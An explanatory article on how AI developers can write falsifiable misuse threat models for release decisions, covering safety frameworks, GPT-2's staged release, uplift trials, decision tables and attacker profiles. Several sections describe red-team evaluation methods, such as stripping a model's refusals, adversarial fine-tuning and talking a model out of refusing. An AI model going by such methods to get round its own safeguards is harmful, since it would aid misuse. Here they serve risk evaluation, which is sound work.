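# What makes a threat model falsifiable in AI release decisions

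## Threat models and release decisions: the background

In artificial intelligence, a threat model describes who could use an AI model to cause which harm, by what steps, and how the model would help. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, write threat models before they decide whether to release a model and to whom. These often describe attacks that have not happened, by people the developer doesn't know, so they are easy to write but hard to check. A threat model can usefully guide a release decision only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some obtainable result would count against it strongly enough to make the developer give it up.

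The term "threat model" comes from computer security. Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker, so security engineers write down what they are protecting and what they assume an attacker can do. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave cryptographers an influential threat model in which the attacker can read, block, alter and forge any message on a network but cannot break the encryption. When the attacker's powers are specified, a claim of security can be shown to be false. For example, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 by which two parties on a network prove their identities to each other. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest but legitimate user could impersonate someone else without breaking the encryption.

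AI developers borrowed the term "threat model" from computer security, where the system under study is usually the target. In a misuse threat model, the AI model is instead the attacker's tool, and the target is, for example, a hospital's network or a city's population, on which the developer cannot test the attack.

The term "threat model" is used in different ways. *Threat Models*, a short reference entry by Pfau, Multicore and Quinn, defines it as a story of how a particular risk plays out, which can cover the whole future of AI. A release decision needs a narrower story because it concerns one model. The story also has to be more than a list of harms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes threat models as plausible pathways to catastrophic harm, but its table of the threat models each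 company covers consists largely of headings such as "Cyber Operations", which no test result could contradict because they only name a concern.

The claim that "AI could help terrorists make biological weapons" is compatible with almost any finding. To become a threat model, it needs an *attacker profile* and a *counterfactual baseline*. The profile states the skills, knowledge, people, money, equipment, time and model access the attacker is assumed to have. The baseline is what the same attacker could do without the model, and *uplift* is the improvement over it. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It can be small even for a dangerous model if an equally capable one is already free to download.

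A benchmark score alone cannot show whether a model would enable harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score and compare models. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, the developer still doesn't know whether those answers would help attackers, who may lack laboratory skill instead. The threat model is the argument that connects the score to the harm.

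### The range of release options

A *release decision* is a choice to withhold a model, limit it to vetted users, offer it with safeguards, or publish its weights. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

A withheld model still carries risk, because staff may use it and thieves may copy it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore requires a published risk analysis for some models that only the company's own staff use. In the most recent case of holding back, Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to tighten security against theft of the weights, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the step proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

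In a limited release, only users whom the developer has checked can use the model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 this way. In a general release with safeguards, customers usually send requests to a model on servers the developer controls. The developer can then refuse requests, filter answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both for every customer to comply, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Bove (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again worldwide about two weeks later.

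An *open-weight* model, one whose weights anybody can download, has no such switch. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what their owners do with them. If it later finds a flaw in the safeguards and publishes a corrected version, people with bad intentions can keep the old one. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a 2024 primer that anyone who holds the weights may also be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. One partial remedy that still works after release is to remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that such curation is prone to error and hard to scale.

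Evidence that arrives after a hosted model's release can still change the release decision, even if it comes too late to prevent the first harm. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, only evidence from before publication can change that decision. The threat model must also cover whatever people may do to the open-weight model for as long as copies survive, including improving it with methods that nobody has invented yet.

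### Frontier safety frameworks as if-then commitments

Developers connect threat models to release decisions through *frontier safety frameworks*, published policies that link levels of model ability to safeguards. Most take the form of if-then commitments. As a Carnegie Endowment primer puts it, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. The primer gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and could keep it at all only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights.

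Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive. The sceptics can sign because they think the commitment will require little of them beyond the testing.

The developer starts from the threat model and asks what a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to occur. This becomes a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers a stated response. Evaluators then test the model with enough *elicitation* (effort to draw out its full ability) that a poor score reflects a real limit. If they can show that the model falls below the threshold, they have a *rule-out*. If they cannot, a cautious developer acts as though the model had crossed it. Several developers did so in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical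 cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

A capability threshold is different from a *risk threshold*, which is a level of expected or probable harm that someone has declared unacceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical risk thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found that AI developers typically do not. Most frameworks therefore use a model's capabilities as a proxy for the danger to the public, and how well that works depends on the threat model behind it.

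METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. Four matter most here.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will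 soon have one. Predicting Anthropic's response to a bad test result therefore now requires knowing the state of the competition as well as the threat model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, but still describes the earlier framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company's staff trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identify the smallest set of abilities that would make each path possible. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. In the same month, Meta replaced its older policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*,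 which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems.

### Falsifiability and its limit

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) to separate the claims of empirical science from other claims. The claim that all swans are white can't be proved by any number of white swans, but a single black one refutes it. On Popper's view, a theory is scientific because it rules out something an observer could see, and a theory compatible with every observation gives no information about the world.

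Claims about misuse rarely rule out any result completely, because they concern probabilities. Suppose a developer claims that at most one novice in a hundred could complete some laboratory task with a model's help. Twenty novices try, and three succeed. If the claim were true, a result at least that bad would occur about once in a thousand such trials. The result does not strictly refute the claim, but it would be unreasonable to keep believing it. Popper recognized this problem and proposed, as a decision about method, treating sufficiently improbable outcomes as ones the hypothesis rules out. Someone still has to decide how improbable is enough. A developer that decides after seeing the data can always choose a threshold that suits it, which is the reason for *pre-commitment*, fixing the test, the threshold and the response before the result is known.

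A developer that dislikes a result can also dispute the assumptions behind the test. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about the apparatus and the conditions. The developer in the example could reply that the three successful novices had more training than they admitted. Such a reply is sometimes correct, so a threat model should state its assumptions in a form that others can check separately.

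Even a clear refutation of a threat model may not change the release decision. A test is *decision-relevant* when at least one possible result would change that decision. If the developer would have shipped the same model with the same safeguards whatever the twenty novices did, the trial was not decision-relevant, even if it was good science.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI ran into most of these difficulties in 2019, before any of the frameworks existed. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text with unusual fluency, and said it would not release the full version because it feared malicious use. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (roughly the same as weights), followed by larger ones in May and August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. OpenAI called this a staged release,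 and the intervals gave outsiders time to study each version.

The February announcement focused more on possible misuses (misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse) than on who might carry them out. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and colleagues, 2019) later sorted possible attackers into low-skilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers able to build a malicious product, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones.

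The baseline was weaker because it compared GPT-2 with journalists. OpenAI cited research at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Testing the threat model required comparing what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 and what he could do without it, by writing the lies himself or paying someone else to. The baseline also changed in August, when two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, OpenAI kept much less out of attackers' hands by withholding its own version.

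OpenAI did not say what finding would lead it to withhold the full model. It had promised to discuss its strategy again after six months, and it listed factors it would weigh, including the ease of misuse and the chance that others would replicate the work. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, which one would expect if the model was harmless, if the delay had worked, or if misuse had escaped notice. OpenAI released the full model in the same announcement, where it also reported an unfavourable finding by researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

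## Stating a claim that a test result could overturn

A developer can turn a worry about misuse into a testable claim by specifying the attacker, their access to the model, the task, the time and budget, the success rates with and without the model, and the harm that would result. Any detail left out gives the claim's defenders a way to explain away an unwelcome result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar template for reporting findings from trials in which researchers give randomly chosen participants access to an AI system and compare them with the rest. The template includes the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. According to the paper, a finding that does not fit this form usually goes beyond the evidence. When a threat model includes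 the same items, a reader can compare it with the finding and see where they disagree.

Take the claim that AI "could help terrorists" make biological weapons. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, described a hypothetical trial that would come close to testing it. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, each with $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. With numbers invented for illustration, the vague claim becomes:

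> People with no more than an undergraduate science degree can use the model, with its refusals removed, to make a harmless virus from start to finish in at least 20% of attempts, within three months and $50,000. With only the internet, at most 5% of such attempts succeed. Among people who want to cause mass deaths, this difference would lead to at least one additional attack per decade that kills more than 1,000 people.

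| Term | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Everyone who succeeds turns out to have worked in a laboratory |
| Access | Removing the refusals also ruins the model's answers about biology |
| Task | Participants write good plans but never produce a virus |
| Rate with the model | Two of 60 participants succeed |
| Time and budget | Participants succeed only after a year |
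| Rate without the model | Just as many people succeed with only the internet |
| Harm | Past groups that obtained a weapon usually failed to kill many people with it |

If the true rate were 20%, two or fewer successes among 60 people would occur in about one trial in 5,000, so the result in the fourth row would be strong evidence against the claim. The comparison between groups matters just as much. A commenter on Righetti's post concluded that if both groups often succeeded, it would be bad news, but safeguards on the model would probably not help.

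Published threat models often lack a success rate. Righetti left open whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action, or 50%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, includes a sample text about a small group of novices with roughly $15,000. The text specifies the attacker, the budget and the task, but it refers to "meaningful assistance" without a success rate or a deadline, so no trial could contradict it until someone said how much help is meaningful. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found similar gaps in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025 specified a comparison with attackers who lack generative AI, but relied on phrases such as "sufficient uplift" and "severe scale". OpenAI's thresholds described what a model can do without specifying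 a comparison.

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. A laboratory trial provides evidence only about the chance of success, so the harm from each success needs separate evidence.

A precise claim is also narrow. If the trial refutes the claim above, the developer learns about novices with three months to spare but very little about a doctoral student with a year, so it needs a separate claim for each attacker that matters. Narrow claims do make tests easier to design. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a decision-maker who fears that a model could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Once the decision-maker limits the concern to developers who work at the facility, the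 testers can ignore the model's skill at researching a target from outside, because an insider already knows the place. They can then concentrate on whether the model can help someone move through the internal network undetected.

### Claims of danger and claims of safety

A claim that a model is safe covers every attempt an attacker might make, so one well-documented success can overturn it. A claim of danger, such as "some user could find a way to get serious help from this model", is true if even one route works, and Popper pointed out that no number of failed searches can refute a bare claim that something exists. The claim of danger becomes refutable only when its author adds a rate, a deadline and the other terms.

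Experts can seem to disagree about what tests show. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Righetti wrote almost the reverse, saying that a model which fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but one which passes is not clearly dangerous.

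The two remarks apply to different kinds of test. Righetti was discussing tests of knowledge and skills that are easier than making a weapon. A model that cannot work out why a laboratory procedure failed probably cannot guide a beginner through a whole project, but a model that can work this out might still be a poor guide. Krueger's remark applies to attempts to produce the dangerous behaviour itself. A success in such a test is hard to dispute, but a failure may mean that the testers tried the wrong thing.

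McCaslin and colleagues give an example similar to Righetti's: a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level ability. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has that ability, so the model needs further testing.

Krueger's remark is too strong as a general rule. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a clean result supports a claim of safety. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. That result is about 14 times as probable if the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates. A developer can therefore test a safety claim if the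 claim states a rate and the test is large enough to detect it.

A safety claim must also state its limits. Engineers in hazardous industries make such claims in a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition in which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". For an AI model, the operating environment includes who can use it and how, so a safety case for a hosted model does not cover a release of its weights.

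*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes the ways new information can damage a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help amateurs break into company networks because it failed a set of hacking exercises. If an amateur breaks in with the model's help, that directly contradicts the claim. If the testers turn out to have given the model too little time, that weakens the evidence without contradicting the claim. If amateurs turn out not to need the skills the exercises tested, the results may be accurate but still not support the claim.

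### From plausibility to observed use

A developer with several claims to test has to decide where to start. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three stages for assessing a possible misuse: plausibility (whether the system can do it at all), performance (how well the system does it) and observed use (whether people actually use the system for it). Testing in this order saves money, since there is little reason to run a long trial of something that skilled testers cannot get the model to do once.

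At the plausibility stage, experts try to produce the misuse themselves. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result attracted attention from policymakers. The exercise supported only a claim of plausibility because it did not compare the chatbot with a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry note that later studies, which did measure uplift, produced less clear results. A failure at this stage is harder to interpret than a success because a better prompt or an extra tool might have changed the outcome. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a margin of safety, with testers treating the misuse as plausible if a model comes close enough that later improvements could close the gap.

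Most of the blanks in the template belong to the performance stage, where researchers measure quality, reliability and cost, and compare the system with the alternatives. For example, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a language model could fake voters' opinions. They sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI's letters only a few percent less often. A much lower response rate to the AI's letters would have counted heavily against the claim that the model could fake voters' opinions.

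Observed use can correct a developer's assumptions about attackers, which laboratory tests cannot check. In the 1980s, according to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities, so the analysts had been wrong about both the attacker and the task.

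This evidence arrives only after a release, too late to change a decision to publish weights. A documented case of misuse can refute the claim that nobody would misuse the model, but attackers hide what they do, so an absence of cases is only weak evidence for it, as OpenAI's uninformative report on GPT-2 showed. Goldstein and Sastry accept that claims about covert use will remain hard to falsify.

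### The decision table

A test that could refute a claim may still not affect any decision. To find out before running it, the developer should make a *decision table*, which lists each possible result and the action that would follow. If every row has the same action, the developer should drop or redesign the test. Gekker and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it.

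In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and which findings would falsify their conclusions. This is only part of what a release decision needs, because the standard's sample table gives an interpretation for each range of scores, and a decision table must give an action. "Requires further testing" counts as an action only if the developer would hold back the release in the meantime.

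Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show formally that, for companies monitoring AI agents already in service, a finding has no value exactly when the best response is the same under every finding. This happens when a company cannot repair anything, or when repairs cost nothing and it would make all of them anyway. The first case applies to an AI developer that cannot move its launch date, and the second to one whose safeguards cost so little that it would use them whatever the test found.

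### A worked example

A decision table has to allow for test errors. A test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it comes out positive when the danger is real, and its *specificity* is the probability that it comes out negative when the danger is absent.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model gives attackers serious uplift. If it does, releasing the model without safeguards would cause a loss of 100 units, on a scale that covers both harm and money. Safeguards cost 5 units and, for simplicity, prevent the whole loss. Without a test, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 10 units (10% of 100), so the developer uses them. It would leave them out only if the chance of uplift fell below 5%.

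Now the developer considers a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The probability that uplift is real and the test misses it is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The probability that uplift is absent and the test is negative is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. A negative result therefore has a probability of 0.83, and the chance of uplift after it is 0.02 ÷ 0.83, or 2.4%. This is below 5%, so the developer would release the model without safeguards. With 40% sensitivity, the chance of uplift after a negative result would be 0.06 ÷ 0.87, or 6.9%, which is above 5%.

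| Sensitivity | Result | Probability of this result | Chance of uplift after it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Positive | 17% | 47% | Use safeguards |
| 80% | Negative | 83% | 2.4% | Release without safeguards |
| 40% | Positive | 13% | 31% | Use safeguards |
| 40% | Negative | 87% | 6.9% | Use safeguards |

The value of a test is how much it lowers the expected loss when the decision-maker makes the best use of the result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also adopts this definition. With the more sensitive test, the developer's expected loss is 5 units after a positive result and 2.4 after a negative one. The probability-weighted average is about 2.85 units, compared with 5 without the test, so the test is worth about 2.15 units and the developer should skip it if it costs more than that. The less sensitive test shifts the developer's estimate from 10%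 to 6.9% or 31%, but it is worth nothing because the developer uses safeguards either way. With these numbers, a test needs a sensitivity of at least 57% to be worth anything.

Whether a test result could change a decision also depends on the starting estimate, as it does in medicine. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient when no further test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that they later added two thresholds for cases in which a test is available. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. For the more sensitive test in the example, the thresholds are about 0.7% and 19%. A developer who thinks the chance of serious uplift is 25% should therefore add safeguards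 straight away, since even a negative result would leave the chance above 5%.

The test has to be better when the possible harm is larger. If the loss were 1,000 units, the developer would want safeguards whenever the chance of uplift exceeded 0.5%. The 80% test would be worthless, because only a test with a sensitivity of about 96% or more could change the decision. Kaur derives the general relationship, showing that a clean result must provide stronger evidence as the harm from a missed danger grows relative to the harm from an unnecessary delay.

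The type of release can reverse which test result would change the decision. Suppose the developer plans to publish the weights, so that users could strip out the safeguards, and withholding them would mean a loss of 30 units. Without a test it would publish, because the expected loss from publishing is only 10 units. A negative result from the 80% test would change nothing, but a positive one would raise the chance of uplift to 47% and lead the developer to withhold the weights. The test's specificity is critical here, because if it were 60% instead of 90%, a positive result would raise the chance to only 18% and the developer would still publish. A model can pass an easy test without being dangerous, so a pass would not persuade anyone to take burdensome measures. This is why Righetti wants developers to agree in advance on tests hard and realistic enough to justify such measures.

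### Can precaution do without a falsifiable claim?

Asking for a claim that a test could refute before taking precautions may seem reckless when the possible harm is mass death. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for risk thresholds with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty, and for response plans that include refusing to release a model.

The worked example supports part of this argument. With only the less sensitive test available, the developer should add safeguards without testing. A developer can be right to act on a small probability, as doctors sometimes do. Where malaria is common and no test is available, fever alone justifies treating a child, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, because the disease can kill and the treatment is fairly cheap. By contrast, doctors want to be nearly certain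 of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy, which is itself harmful, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

A doctor who treats a fever as malaria without a test still relies on claims that evidence could overturn, such as how common malaria is in the district, how often it kills and how much harm the treatment does. If malaria disappeared from the district, fever would no longer justify the treatment. The claim that a model "could help terrorists" doesn't rest on any claims that could be tested this way. It could justify a warning label or a permanent ban equally well, and it gives no basis for deciding when to lift either. Excessive caution can also do harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

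Some advocates of precaution would shift the burden of proof to developers. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk sectors do, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Without that evidence, a developer would have to hold the model back. The developer would still need to make a falsifiable claim that the model is safe, specifying against which attackers, with what access and up to what rate of success.

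In the hardest case, the harm is so large that no feasible test could change the decision. The developer can then reasonably adopt safeguards without testing the model, but it should state the probability of harm it assumes and what would lead it to reconsider. For example, it might reconsider if a better test became available, or if an equally capable model became free to download, which would lower the marginal risk.

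## Specifying the attacker

Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 2% of its attempts. An attacker who can make five independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵). With 100 attempts, the chance would be about 87%. The developer can't tell whether a 2% success rate is reassuring until it decides which of these attackers it is worried about.

The testers' skill matters as much as the number of attempts. A claim that a model is safe needs testers at least as capable as the attacker, because professional hackers might still succeed with the model's help where beginners failed. To show that a model is dangerous, the testers must be no more capable than the attacker, since a professional's success might be beyond a beginner using the same model.

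Even extensive testing can be inconclusive if the attacker isn't specified. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most models fell in a "yellow zone" of risk for biology and chemistry. It states that claiming more would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

Results from different developers are also hard to compare if each assumed a different attacker. Zhang gives a parallel from finance, where six major agencies rate companies on their environmental and social records. Correlations between the agencies' ratings range from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies chose different attributes to rate.

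### Six attributes and their tiers

Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Tiers, from least to most capable |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | *Basic*: prompts a model through an existing interface. *Intermediate*: runs a model on their own equipment. *Advanced*: builds automated workflows around it. *Expert*: changes its weights. *Pioneer*: invents new techniques |
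| Prior domain knowledge | *Uninformed*: has no relevant knowledge. *Aware*: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol. *Educated*: can plan an approach. *Skilled*: does the work and solves problems alone. *Authoritative*: has intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | *Siloed*: one to four people who share all the tasks. *Group*: up to about 12, with an informal leader. *Specialized*: up to 30, with defined roles. *Structured*: up to 100, under a central command. *Institutional*: more than 100, with knowledge that outlasts any member |
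| Operational infrastructure | *General*: what anyone can get. *Privileged*: access to restricted facilities, such as a university laboratory. *Dedicated*: their own purpose-built facilities. *Extensive*: large facilities they can keep running |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

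Technical sophistication means skill with AI, while prior domain knowledge means skill in biology, hacking or whatever else the attack requires. A microbiologist who has only used AI to ask a chatbot questions has plenty of domain knowledge and little technical sophistication. Domain knowledge affects what the model could add, because a beginner needs it to fill gaps in their knowledge, whereas an expert might use it to plan or to work faster. The upper knowledge tiers also require tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing the work, because research found that a lack of it held back past weapons programmes.

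An attacker's infrastructure is what they already have, as distinct from what they could still buy with their financial capacity. Someone with $100,000 and no laboratory may take months to get equipment that a student with laboratory access can use tomorrow.

Zhang based the money and time tiers on past attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. For time, Zhang used 272 American terrorism cases, about 5% of which involved less than a day of planning. The figures for cyberattacks instead measure how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed (a median of 14 days in 2025). Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both sets of figures as rough proxies. Most of these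 attackers worked without AI, which might make an attack cheaper or faster, so these figures are only a starting point.

The tiers can be hard to apply. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized graduate researcher who has used AI only through basic consumer interfaces. That description fits the Basic tier, but Zhang codes the researcher as Intermediate, the tier for people who run models on their own equipment. Someone in that tier could download a model whose refusals somebody else had removed, so the two codings require different tests.

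### RAND's single scale

RAND, an American research organisation, had already put attackers on a single scale in a 2024 report about protecting model weights from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, later applied the same five tiers to the theft of research ideas. Each tier covers operations up to roughly the following size:

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
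|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the organisation |
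| 4. Leading state groups, routine operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
| 5. Leading states, top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

By definition, attackers in each tier can do everything that attackers in lower tiers can. This suits a company deciding how well to guard its weights, because security that stops a crime syndicate should also stop an amateur. It suits misuse less well, because an attacker may be strong in one respect and weak in another. Zhang's graduate researcher has as little money as an amateur but is as patient as a syndicate, and also has training in microbiology, which RAND's scale doesn't cover.

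Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A disgruntled employee may have little money or hacking skill but can already get into the building and the network. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. A misuse test would have to treat the two separately because they need help with different things.

However, RAND's scale is easier to use. A reader can picture each of its five attackers, while Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 combinations, far more than any developer could test.

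### From attributes to test settings

An attacker's prior domain knowledge determines who should take part in a trial. Zhang suggests using people with doctoral training, rather than second-year undergraduates, to represent the graduate researcher. If evaluators test the model alone, they can supply the attacker's knowledge as hints. Otherwise the model may fail at a step that the attacker could have done without it, and the evaluators would wrongly count the failure as a sign of safety.

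The attacker's technical sophistication determines what testers may do to the model. Testers imitating a Basic attacker use only prompts, including attempts to talk the model out of its refusals. Testers imitating an Expert may also *fine-tune* the model (train it further on chosen examples) and remove its refusals altogether.

Model access also affects what testers may do. Zhang's six attributes leave it out because it depends on the release decision. Even an Expert can't change the weights of a hosted model without stealing them, unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. If the weights are open, one Expert can remove the refusals and post the result for everyone else. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore test a version without refusals, even if its threat model concerns beginners. OpenAI went further and adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss before publishing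 it. Meta typically tests its models before adding safeguards, and it says it would update its published risk report if a closed model became open.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for developers, recommends finding the lowest level of access at which testers succeed. If testers succeed only when they have the weights, the developer could still offer the model on its own servers.

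An attacker's funds determine the number of attempts and the *token budget*, the amount of text the model may read and write during a task. According to Zhang, the UK AI Security Institute found that models with larger token budgets succeeded more often at hacking tasks, so earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what attackers could do. Extra attempts help most when the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker can tell when he has got in, but a novice with a hundred AI-written laboratory plans may not know which would work. The right number of attempts to assume therefore depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as his funds.

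Evaluators should give participants the software and equipment that an attacker with the specified infrastructure would have, and explain why the two match. In cybersecurity, evaluators also have to specify the target. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged some methods feasible even for amateurs because those methods rely on the victim's mistakes, such as exposed passwords. If the practice network contains no such mistakes, the test may understate what an amateur could do to an ordinary company.

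The attacker's organizational capacity and time horizon determine how many people the trial should involve and how long it should last. One person working for an afternoon is a poor stand-in for a group that can divide up the work and come back to it the next day. Participants also need time to get used to the test environment, or evaluators may end up measuring how quickly people learn the software.

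No developer can match a serious attacker in every respect, and trying to may be dangerous or unethical. Where testers have less time or expertise than the attacker, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests compensating, for example by giving the testers more access to the model or breaking the task into pieces. Evaluators should then allow for any remaining gap when they interpret the result.

### How developers describe attackers

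Few published frameworks describe the attacker precisely enough for an evaluator to choose these settings. Zhang collected every description of an attacker that twelve developers' frameworks gave for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as of April 2026.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, came closest to a usable profile. Its 2024 policy describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing power, has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". An evaluator could recruit such people and give them that deadline and budget. The policy still does not specify the attacker's tools or how large a chance is "substantial".

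Other developers specified only education. Amazon mentioned someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft's section on weapons distinguished doctoral training from a general scientific education. Some frameworks relied on labels. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, since replaced, referred to "well-resourced state actors", and Microsoft's referred to a "well-resourced and expert actor". On RAND's scale, "well-resourced" could plausibly mean a budget of either $1 million or $1 billion.

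Anthropic described several attackers who might seek weapons of mass destruction but none who might carry out cyberattacks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described neither kind of attacker.

In several of the same frameworks, developers promise realistic testing. OpenAI aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", and Microsoft aims to extrapolate from the evaluators' resources to those of attackers. Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test was realistic unless the developer has specified the attacker. If a framework doesn't state the attacker's budget, for instance, an outsider cannot tell whether the evaluators spent enough.

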